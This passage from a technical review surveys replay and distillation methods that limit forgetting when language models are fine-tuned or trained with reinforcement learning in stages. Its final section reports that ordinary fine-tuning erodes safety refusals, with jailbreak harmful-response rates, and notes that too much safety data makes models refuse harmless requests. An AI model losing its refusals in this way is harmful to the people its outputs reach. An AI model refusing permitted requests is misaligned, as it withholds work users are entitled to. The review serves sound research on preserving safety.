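$$\theta_{\mathrm{slow}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{slow}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{fast}}$$

The finished model uses only the slow adapter. With $\beta=0.995$, this adapter averages over roughly the last 200 updates, which smooths out changes that helped on only one batch or task. Raising $\beta$ to 0.999 cut accuracy from about 76% to 58%, probably because the run was too short. At $\beta=0.999$, the starting value still makes up 79% of the slow adapter after the run's roughly 240 updates (fifteen datasets of 1,000 examples, in batches of 64).

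The table shows accuracy on those 15 datasets, mostly text classification, for the 2020-era model T5-Large. Every run replayed one old example for every four new ones.

| Buffer size | Reservoir | Random, equal quotas | Most surprising | Random, slow adapter | Most surprising, slow adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| 300 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
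| 500 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| 1,500 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

In the main comparison, choosing examples by surprise scored 72.1%, against 69.1% for reservoir sampling. Judging from the table, much of this gap seems to come from the quotas, though the reservoir runs also updated the buffer at a different time. Compared with random examples under equal quotas, surprise gained 0.7 points with a buffer of 300 or 500 examples, 1.5 with 1,500, and nothing with 150. The smallest buffer holds only ten examples from each dataset, and the ten hardest may be too unusual to represent it.

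Selecting examples by surprise helped more in a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, with 68.5% accuracy against 50.5% for replay without it. That test covered a single task order and seems to have used the plain baseline without quotas. When Hazard and colleagues continued pretraining on five academic subjects, surprise did no better than random selection (a perplexity of 15.72 against 15.66, where lower is better). The slow adapter lowered perplexity to 11.63, so averaging the weights mattered much more there than how the examples were chosen.

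### When a high loss means a bad example

Examples with wrong labels also have high loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are mislabeled and the model gives each correct label a probability of 98%. The loss is then 0.02 on a correct label and at least 3.9 on a wrong one, so a rule that keeps the 20 examples with the highest loss will keep all ten mislabeled ones, which will make up half of its selection.

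Scoring only the labels worked badly in Hazard and colleagues' tests, reaching 61.2% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for scoring whole sequences. They blame imbalance, since the buffer would fill with the few classes that surprised the model most, but label errors may also have contributed. Averaging over the whole sequence dilutes a wrong label, which adds only about 0.04 to the score of a 100-token example, but it can still favour garbled or very unusual text. Hazard and colleagues describe an older method, InfoRS, that guards against this by also checking whether the model can learn each example and discarding those it can't.

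Another safeguard is to score each old example by how much its loss has risen since the new training began, as Thede and colleagues do in the algorithm that also sets the replay share. A garbled page whose loss stays at 8 scores zero, while a clean page whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5 scores 0.5. The algorithm would therefore replay the clean page, whereas choosing the page with the higher loss would select the garbled one.

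To check whether this directs replay to what the model is forgetting, they measured forgetting in each category of general text while Nemotron learned German, with and without replay. Fixed replay reduced forgetting roughly evenly across categories. If one category lost 0.10 more than another without replay, it still lost about 0.08 more with a fixed 32% share, but only about 0.04 more with the scores, at an average share of 24%. The more a category was forgotten without replay, the more the algorithm tended to oversample it (correlation 0.88). This is better evidence for selection than a change in the average score, because it shows that the extra replay went to the text the model was forgetting most.

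Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, estimate forgetting with a formula inspired by human memory. Each stored example has a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and decays at every step:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha+\gamma\,\phi(\ell_t)}{S_t}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a base rate of decay, $\phi(\ell_t)$ rises with the example's loss, $\gamma$ sets how much the loss counts, and $S_t$ is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets its strength $m$ to 1 and raises its stability, so it decays more slowly. The chance of replay is proportional to $m^{-\zeta}$, so with $\zeta=1$ an example at half strength is twice as likely to be replayed as one at full strength. The intervals between replays also grow over time.

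Lu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. With the sampling rule and the new schedule together, average scores across two mathematics tests and one of academic knowledge were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with uniform replay. The sampling rule alone added 0.4 to 1.0 points. There was little forgetting to prevent, since uniform replay beat no replay by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Because a high loss speeds up the decay, a mislabelled example that the model never learns would keep returning.

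### Distance between tasks and variety within them

Other methods choose examples without looking at the model's loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InsCL*, replay more from old tasks that differ from the new one, on the reasoning that similar new data already helps the model retain an old task. They turn the written instructions of each task into vectors and compute the Wasserstein distance between two tasks, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. If $W_{j,i}$ is the distance between old task $j$ and new task $i$, the amount replayed from task $j$ is

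$$\alpha_j=\frac{W_{j,i}}{\sum_k W_{k,i}}\,\alpha$$

With three old tasks at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a budget of 600 examples, the method replays 100, 200 and 300 examples from them, respectively. Wang and colleagues also favour varied instructions within each task. GPT-4 labels each instruction with tags describing what the model must do, and the instruction's score is $\sum_t \log(N/f_t)$, where $N$ is the number of stored instructions and $f_t$ is how often tag $t$ occurs. Among 1,000 instructions, a tag that appears ten times adds 4.6 and one that appears 500 times adds 0.7, so instructions with many rare tags score highest.

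LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned on 16 groups of tasks in three different orders. The table gives the average score on earlier tasks, as a percentage of what a model trained only on each task achieves.

| How the replayed examples were chosen | Score on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| No replay | 80.8 |
| Typical examples, found by clustering | 83.9 |
| The instruction least like those of the new task | 86.2 |
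| Typical instructions, found by clustering | 91.7 |
| Random | 92.0 |
| Random, with amounts set by task distance | 93.3 |
| Random, favouring instructions with rare tags | 93.5 |
| Task distance and rare tags together (InsCL) | 93.7 |

Random replay recovered 11 points, and the full InsCL method added another 1.7. The comparison may be flawed, because the printed formula divides $\alpha$ among all the old tasks, while the experiments allow 200 examples for each. If the code followed the formula as printed, InsCL did better with much less replay.

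Clustering, which was meant to add variety, did worse than random selection. Examples with long instructions and short inputs had almost identical vectors, so the rule picked near-duplicates. The clustering step in Self-Synthesized Rehearsal also made little difference. The rule of replaying the instruction least like the new ones came from *Dynosaur* (2023). *Dynosaur* reported that choosing tasks by the diversity of their instructions improved performance on unseen tasks more than choosing by the diversity of their data. The LLaMA test used a version of this rule that took one instruction from each old task and drew all 200 examples from it. An old task may be a group of dozens of smaller tasks, so one instruction covers it very poorly, which probably explains why the rule recovered only about half as much as random replay. *Dynosaur* also aimed to improve performance on unseen tasks, while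 the LLaMA test aimed to preserve performance on old ones, and a model can get better at unfamiliar tasks while it forgets familiar ones.

### Choosing new data that serves a target

*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that selects which examples in the current batch should update the model and stores nothing for later replay. It assumes that a developer has a few examples of the task that matters and a large pool of general training data. The method selects examples so that training on the pool improves performance on that task.

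Each training example gets the score

$$s_i=g_i\cdot g_\star$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $g_\star$ is the gradient of the target examples. A positive score means that a small step on the example should also lower the target loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the method keeps the four highest-scoring examples out of every eight. In reinforcement learning it drops those with negative scores.

The method can score examples once for the whole model or separately in each layer. Take a model with two layers, one weight in each, and a batch of two examples:

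| | Gradient in layer 1 | Gradient in layer 2 | Score for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | – |
| Example A | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Example B | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Ordinary training averages the two examples, which gives an update of (4, 0) and leaves layer 2 unchanged. Global selection drops B and uses A in both layers, so the update is (10, −1), which moves layer 2 the wrong way. Selection by layer uses A in layer 1 and B in layer 2, which gives an update of (10, 1) and helps the target in both layers.

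Real models seem to have this problem. In Llama-3.2-1B, one early layer produced scores 22 to 38 times as large as those from the next-highest-scoring type of layer in the same block, so it largely determined the global ranking. Some other layers' rankings of the same examples were almost unrelated to that layer's ranking.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned that model on general instruction or question-answering data, with 16 target examples. The scores below measure overlap with reference answers.

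| Target task | Whole batch | Global selection | Selection by layer | Only the 16 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 22.4 | 22.7 | 29.3 | 32.8 |
| Answering from a given passage | 4.9 | 13.7 | 48.3 | 51.1 |
| Open questions, no passage | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| SQuAD questions without their passages | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Dropping half of each batch at random changed little, so the gains came from the scores. But the jump from 4.9 to 48.3 is less impressive than it looks, since training on the 16 examples alone did slightly better. The model mainly had to learn to answer briefly, which a few examples can teach. On questions that require knowledge, selection by layer gained about one point. A test on Qwen3-1.7B is closer to ordinary instruction tuning. With a broad instruction mixture as the pool, selection by layer raised accuracy on competition mathematics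 from 57.1% to 60.6%, and global selection raised it to 58.3%. Gains were smaller when the pool already resembled the target.

The RLHF experiment used PPO to make GPT-Neo-2.7B less toxic, and computed the target gradient from the expected reward. Global selection reached the same reward as 80 steps of standard PPO in a quarter to a third as many steps, and selection by layer took about a fifth as many. Both selection methods also left the model with roughly a tenth of the toxicity that standard PPO did.

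Scoring added about 20% to the time per step for a 360-million-parameter model and 8% at 1.1 billion. At 3 billion it added nothing, because skipping half the examples in the weight update saved as much time as the scoring took. In principle, a developer could use a sample of earlier data as the target and drop new examples that conflict with it. Hu and colleagues' targets were skills they wanted to improve, so their results don't show whether this filtering would prevent forgetting.

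### Does selection beat more random replay?

SuRe needs one extra forward pass over each new dataset. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so scoring an example takes about a third as long as training on it. The table below uses Hazard and colleagues' results for a buffer of 300 and shows the compute used for replay and scoring per new example, in units of one full training pass.

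| Choice of examples | Old examples per new example | Extra cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 0.50 | 73.4 |
| Most surprising | 1/4 | 0.58 | 73.0 |
| Random | 1/4 | 0.25 | 72.3 |
| Most surprising | 1/8 | 0.46 | 70.7 |
| Random | 1/8 | 0.13 | 69.1 |

Random replay at twice the rate did slightly better than surprise-based selection and used less compute. Its advantage was larger at the lower rates. These runs made only one pass over each dataset, however, and longer training would spread the compute for scoring over several passes, which would favour selection.

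Choosing surprising examples does save storage, since 300 of them did as well as 1,500 random ones. That matters if a privacy rule or a contract limits how much old data a developer may keep. Without such a limit, storing a few thousand more short texts costs almost nothing.

Thede and colleagues' algorithm takes more computation. It scores two candidates for every example it trains on, which adds about two thirds of a training pass. It also needs a reference model for the new data, which they made by training a separate copy of the model on that data to convergence. They compared the algorithm with training on all the available replay data, which used about twice as many tokens. On Nemotron, the model trained this way forgot slightly less but learned the new text less well. One run of the algorithm may still take less computation than trying several fixed replay shares. MSSR adds little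 computing time because it mostly reuses losses from ordinary training. InsCL needs GPT-4 to tag the instructions, and it calculates distances from the instructions alone, not the full data.

Developers who still have the original source can also draw new random examples throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on one fixed buffer for 24 epochs memorised it, and its perplexity on held-out text rose from 24.6 to 172. When the researchers redrew the replayed text every epoch, they saw no forgetting in the domain it came from, and a 10% replay share worked better than 30%. Other domains were not protected, so fresh samples still have to cover every kind of text the model needs to retain. Fresh samples of safety data likewise need a balance of easy and difficult examples.

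## How do reasoning models keep earlier skills through successive stages of reinforcement learning?

Developers of reasoning models now run several stages of reinforcement learning in a row, for example maths, then code, then general conversation, and each stage can damage what an earlier one taught. In reinforcement learning, replayed data can be fresh without new source text, because the developer stores a prompt and a way of scoring the answer, and the model writes a new answer each time the prompt comes up.

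To limit the loss of earlier skills, some developers mix prompts from several domains, some order the stages carefully, and some finish by training the model to imitate its own earlier checkpoints. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because companies usually train them once and have no second version for comparison. Most of the controlled experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

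### What a replayed prompt does

InstructGPT's PPO-ptx replayed finished documents, which the model learned to predict. A replayed prompt comes with no target text, so only the reward can teach the model anything. Most recent reasoning models learn from that reward through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

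$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If six answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the prompt has no effect on the weights. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of a useful group is

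$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

A group of eight attempts at a prompt has an 8% chance of including both successes and failures when the model's success rate is 99%, and a 57% chance when it is 90%. Replayed prompts therefore have little effect on an intact skill and much more on one that has started to slip. But the chance is also only 8% at a success rate of 1%, so prompt replay is a poor way to restore a skill that the model has almost entirely lost.

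In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a little of this replay to their maths training. After each pass over the data, they removed the problems the model always or never solved. They then put back 1% of the always-solved problems, in case the model forgot them during the next pass, and 10% of the never-solved ones, in case it had become able to solve them.

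Replaying prompts takes more compute than replaying documents because the model has to write every answer, and in Nemotron-Cascade's coding stage an answer could run to 48,000 tokens. Checking times also differ between domains. A simple rule can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running the tests on one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after the team made the checks asynchronous. In a mixed batch, the slow checks may hold up the quick ones, which is a practical reason to train on one domain at a time.

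Replay with a reward also protects only the behaviour that the reward measures. For example, replaying maths prompts with a right-or-wrong reward should keep the answers correct, but the model's tone or the length of its explanations can still change.

### Mixing the domains

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. The model's reinforcement learning begins with tasks that rules or tests can check, including maths, competitive programming and 41 kinds of logic problem. Training then gradually adds general tasks, such as question answering and creative writing, which a reward model scores. The earlier tasks remain in training, so the model keeps practising the skills it learned first.

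MiniMax produced its two released versions in one three-week run on 512 GPUs, and the smaller-budget version came from an intermediate phase. A controlled experiment on a separate 32-billion-parameter model compared reinforcement learning algorithms on a single maths dataset, so it did not test the effect of task order. To measure how much forgetting the gradual schedule prevents, a developer would need a matching run that drops the checkable tasks when the general ones are added.

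Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, tested a related schedule on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 worked maths solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning on maths alone, followed by maths, science, code, logic, tables and simulation (predicting a program's output, or the input that produced a given output) together. They also trained versions that skipped the maths-only stage, and versions that skipped both that stage and the fine-tuning. The table gives the average over 16 benchmarks.

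| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, maths only, then all domains | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then all domains | 57.7 | 47.0 |
| All domains from the start | 55.1 | 41.9 |

The full schedule beat the version without the maths-only stage on all 16 benchmarks with Qwen and on 15 with Llama. The comparison is controlled, but removing a stage probably also shortens training, which may explain part of the gap. The original recipe brought almost no gain on Llama, so the researchers started from the instruction-tuned model and split the maths stage into medium and hard problems.

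Scores after each stage give more direct evidence about forgetting. In both models, reinforcement learning on maths alone lowered code and simulation scores, and the mixed stage restored them. Maths scores kept rising in the mixed stage, which still included maths prompts. Pang and colleagues did not train a version whose last stage left out maths, so their results show that a mixed stage can repair earlier damage, but not how much maths skill the models would have lost without the replayed prompts.

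Replaying earlier material does not always help. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems in order of difficulty in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*. They measured forgetting as the relative drop from a model's average accuracy just after learning each level to its average accuracy at the end (their printed formula has the opposite sign). Without any measures to prevent forgetting, the drop ranged from 0.5% to 2.4%.

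Adding random problems from the previous level increased forgetting in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B on competition problems, forgetting rose from 2.4% to 5.0% and overall accuracy fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. Each figure is the average of four runs.

A second experiment suggests that the choice of replayed problems contributed to the harm in the first. Replaying 100 random problems from only the previous level left average forgetting at 1.2%. Keeping problems from every earlier level reduced it to 0.8%, and choosing them by their estimated influence on the model's predictions reduced it to 0.5%. Overall accuracy rose by a point on one dataset and barely changed on the other two. The team repeated the small replay set until it matched the size of the new data, and lowered the learning rate to avoid overfitting. If they also repeated examples in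 the first experiment, memorisation could plausibly explain the harm.

Yang and colleagues' best method used elastic weight consolidation instead of replay. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and performance on earlier levels improved after later training in all nine combinations. They also argue mathematically that training on a curriculum causes forgetting unless it includes something like this penalty. In their model, each level's loss is bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at different weights. For example, if two levels have curvatures 1 and 2 and lowest points at 0 and 1, training fully on the second leaves an average loss of 0.25 over the two. The penalty can move the weight to the best compromise, 2/3, where the average is 0.17. The paper claims that the right penalty removes forgetting entirely, but under its own formula some remains. A large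 network may well have weights that suit both levels, and the improvement on earlier levels suggests that these models did.

### Training the domains in order

Wang and colleagues trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on one domain at a time instead of mixing domains. The order ran from general to specialised: human preferences (RLHF), instruction following, maths, code, and finally software repair. They argue that this is safe because reinforcement learning resists forgetting.

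Their first reason is that the model generates its own training data, so old behaviour keeps appearing in the samples as long as it remains useful. In supervised fine-tuning, earlier examples disappear unless the developer replays them. They add that reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes without requiring particular tokens, so it doesn't push the model to lose knowledge that still earns reward. Finally, the rewards overlap between domains, since less rambling and fewer errors help in almost all of them. They accept that forgetting can still occur when two domains have similar prompts and conflicting rewards, so they removed maths and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. Leaving maths prompts in had lowered the model's score on a maths competition by about 2%.

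A model's own samples can protect an old skill only to the extent that the new prompts call for it. A model training on maths problems writes no creative fiction, so its samples cannot protect that skill, just as InstructGPT's own responses did not protect its translation. Overlap between the rewards probably matters more, and the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model that answers with or without visible reasoning show what happens when the rewards do not overlap.

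| Test | After fine-tuning | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (quality of responses) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
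| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

From the maths stage on, the drops are small. Scores on the first four tests ended 0.4 to 2.2 points below their peaks, and noisy scores usually end a little below their peak anyway. But RLHF lowered the instruction-following score by 20.7 points. The reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like, which can conflict with instructions such as a strict word limit, and the RLHF prompts resembled those in the test. The next stage reversed the drop because it trained instruction following directly.

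Instruction training could in turn harm the quality of responses. The checker for "write a summary within 300 words" only counts words, so a badly written summary within the limit gets full marks. For the models that always reason before answering, the team therefore kept the RLHF reward during instruction training. An answer that broke the instruction scored 0, and one that followed it scored 1 plus a value between 0 and 1 from the RLHF reward model. This amounts to replaying an old reward on new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version still fell from 89.9 to 86.3 on ArenaHard, though it gained 37.8 points on IFEval.

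These stage-by-stage scores come from three related models, each compared with its own earlier checkpoints. The team did not train a model on all the domains at once, or put one through the same sequence with supervised fine-tuning. The results show that a sequence of stages can work without replay between them, but not that it beats mixing or that reinforcement learning kept the losses small. *Retaining by Doing* is better evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning because it compared that method directly with supervised fine-tuning.

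The best order also did not carry over to Nvidia's next model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any token. They trained instruction following before RLHF, an order that had given much worse results on the earlier model. The fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and reward model had all changed, and the reward model now reasoned about two responses before scoring them. RLHF with the new reward model had a negligible effect on instruction following, so it made sense to run it later and repair any loss in response quality.

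They also found that careful ordering "does not fully eliminate capability drift" as the number of training environments grows. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which hurt maths, and RLHF could still trade off against instruction following. When RLHF included answers without visible reasoning, instruction following fell so far that the gains of the earlier stage could not be fully recovered. The report describes these changes in words and gives no table of scores after each stage, so the size of the drift is hard to judge.

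The same team mixed domains where that did no harm. One stage combined multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%), and scores improved without any visible loss elsewhere. However, adding other domains to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated tests. Mixing therefore does not always prevent interference, although these findings come from developing a single model.

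### Distilling from earlier checkpoints

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model that went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. The developers ended with on-policy distillation to recover skills lost along the way. In this step, the model writes its own answers, and a teacher model's probabilities replace the reward. The teachers were the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts came from their training sets, so this is prompt replay with a different scoring method.

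The advantage of each token is

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token that the student wrote, and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that point. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.6. The advantage is $\log(0.6/0.3)=\log 2\approx 0.69$, so the update makes the token more probable. If the student had given 0.6 as well, the advantage would be zero. For a token to which the student gave 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.1, it is $\log(0.1/0.4)\approx -1.39$, and the update makes the token less probable.

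Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a given point, the advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat A_t\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}\big)$$

so the updates pull the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The KL loss on replayed text, which Marek and colleagues used, also compares a model with its earlier version, but on text that is fixed beforehand. In GLM-5's method the student's current answers decide where the comparison takes place. This directs the training to the mistakes the student now makes, but a good approach that it no longer tries will seldom appear in its answers, and the teacher can correct only what the student writes.

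In distillation, the teacher scores every token, while an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole answer. The teacher's scores also don't depend on comparing a group of answers to the same prompt. GLM-5's reasoning stage used groups of 32 answers with a batch size of 32, while its distillation stage used one answer per prompt with a batch size of 1,024. If those batch sizes count prompts, both stages handled 1,024 answers per batch, but distillation covered 32 times as many prompts. This helps replay because a short stage can cover many more of the old skills.

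The GLM-5 report's description of the distillation stage does not compare scores with and without it, so the claim that distillation prevented forgetting rests on the developers' judgement of one production run.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 used a similar method, with distillation in the middle of the sequence, after the mixed-domain stage, and three teachers. The maths teacher was the model after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The second teacher had gone through RLHF from the same starting point, and the third was the best checkpoint from the instruction and mixed-domain stages. Because all three came from the same fine-tuned model, they shared the student's vocabulary, and their answers were fairly similar to its own.

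On the AIME 2025 maths competition, distillation raised the score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the maths teacher and recovering the roughly two points the model had lost since supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary GRPO on maths reached 91.0 after 25 steps from the same starting point. The table compares distillation with RLHF on two parts of ArenaHard.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
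|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Both comparisons start from the same checkpoint, so they are good evidence that distillation is faster. The saving may be larger than the difference in step counts, because distillation used 512 answers per step and the report's usual RLHF settings used 2,048. If those settings applied here, distillation needed about a twelfth as many answers. But the step counts exclude the teacher's own RLHF training. Distillation takes little compute when a developer already has a suitable teacher checkpoint, as developers who train in stages do.

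The comparisons do not show how much forgetting remained in the finished model. Four more stages followed the distillation, and the first, RLHF, used a KL penalty of 0.03 to preserve skills in other domains. Comparing the final model with a version trained without distillation would show whether the recovered skills lasted, but the developers did not publish such a version.

### Forgetting within a single run

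A model can also lose abilities within a single stage, even while its average score is rising. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps for 500 steps. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 of the held-out questions, but 62% more questions (4,553) were each solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints. The researchers found a similar gap in four other kinds of task, including online shopping and using a Python interpreter.

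The 62% overstates how much knowledge the model had and then lost. If each of 100 checkpoints independently has a 5% chance of solving a question, there is an 88% chance that at least three of them will solve it. Small changes in the weights can flip a doubtful answer between right and wrong, so some of the gap reflects unstable answers rather than forgotten skills.

Bian and colleagues then used the saved checkpoints as teachers for the best one. Every few steps, their method picks the checkpoint that solves the most problems the student still gets wrong, giving extra weight to problems that recent teachers have failed to fix. It distills only on the student's wrong answers, and only for problems the teacher solves more often than the student does. A checkpoint with a lower overall score can still be a useful teacher. In one run, the strongest teacher scored 54.9% and could solve 57 of the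 questions the student still missed, while a checkpoint from halfway through training scored 52.8% but could solve 78.

On seven question-answering tests, the method raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 38.8% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 47.8% to 50.4% for Qwen3-4B. These are controlled comparisons with the checkpoint from which distillation started, on test questions that played no part in choosing teachers. Ablations on two of the tests show that the selection rules matter:

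| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Distillation, no filtering of problems or answers | 42.7 | 35.3 |
| Distillation, teachers chosen at random | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| Best merging of checkpoints, no further training | 43.7 | 36.2 |
| Merging combined with more reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 37.4 |
| Full method | 45.4 | 37.9 |

Without the filter, distillation did worse than merging the checkpoints' weights, which takes no further training. A teacher that is weaker overall presumably makes the student worse on problems the student could already solve. The full method beats merging with more reinforcement learning by only about half a point, so a developer who has already merged checkpoints may gain little from switching.

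Even with the filters, the student lost some abilities while recovering others. On 2,000 validation questions, the best distilled version of Qwen3-4B correctly answered 60 that its starting checkpoint had missed, but got 45 wrong that the checkpoint had answered correctly. The net gain of 15 questions is about one and a half standard errors, and the researchers chose that version by its score on the same questions. At least one earlier checkpoint had solved each of the 60, so the gains look like recovered abilities rather than new ones.

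## Can replayed safety examples preserve refusals during later fine-tuning?

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, and later training can erase this like any other learned behaviour. Developers usually teach it with harmful requests paired with refusals, but customers who fine-tune the model for their own work rarely include such examples. Replaying some safety examples alongside the new data usually preserves the refusals, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and not every team that tested replay measured this effect.

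### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and measured the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. After one pass over Alpaca, this share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased it further. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite one proposed reason in *SafeAnchor*, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If a model refuses because it has learned to open with an apology, a small change to those tokens can remove the refusal.

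Qi and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. The first 250 reversed more than a third of the increase in harmful responses from fine-tuning, but using 1,000 brought no further improvement. They noted that OpenAI had aligned the original model with RLHF, whose effects a few hundred supervised examples may not reproduce.

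Adding too many safety examples can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Their models had no earlier safety training, so this wasn't replay, but the effect of the amount is still informative. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the mixture, greatly reduced harmful responses without lowering scores on general benchmarks. With 2,000, LLaMA-7B responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Most of the added examples were refusals, so the model may have learned to react to alarming words instead of the request itself.

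Models that Bianchi and colleagues trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") still complied fairly often when the same request was phrased as an instruction to write a guide. Replay data therefore has to cover different phrasings as well as different topics.

### Generating the safety examples

Developers usually keep their safety data private, as they do their pretraining text. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) therefore have the model generate its own safety examples for replay. They tell the model that it has refused a request on some topic, ask it to repeat the request, and supply the first few words of its reply, which the model completes by inventing a request. They repeat this 512 times for each of 38 safety topics, then remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that is unusually easy or hard to predict.

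The same model then answers every remaining request. A separate classifier, WildGuard, looks for unsafe answers, which typically make up less than 10%. Fang and colleagues replace each unsafe answer with a refusal, which they get by adding a note that the request is harmful and should be refused. The safety examples then replace 10% of the task examples in the fine-tuning data, and up to half of the safety examples are rewritten refusals. Generating and checking the safety data took about 13 minutes on one GPU, and a developer can reuse the data for later tasks.

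Fang and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on the safety gap, which measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the original safety data. The bound is a sum of several terms, one of which is proportional to $(1-r)/r$, where $r$ is the replay fraction, so it shrinks as $r$ grows. The others depend on how much the generated requests differ from the developer's and how much the model's answers differ from those in the original safety data. Replay should therefore preserve safety if there is enough of it and it closely resembles the original data.

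The bound's constants are unspecified, so developers cannot use it to choose a replay fraction. It also failed to predict the effect of raising $r$ from 10% to 30%. That change cuts $(1-r)/r$ from 9 to 2.3, but it raised the harmful-response rate of Llama 3 fine-tuned on school mathematics from 0.86% to 8.07% on a set of jailbreak prompts. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data introduces noise. Alternatively, the supply of rewritten refusals may have run out, leaving the larger mix with a smaller proportion of them.

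The table gives average harmful-response rates, in percent, over five fine-tuning tasks and four sets of harmful requests. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Aegis and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets, which the team also mixed in at 10% after removing answers labelled unsafe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | BeaverTails | Aegis | Generated replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
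| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

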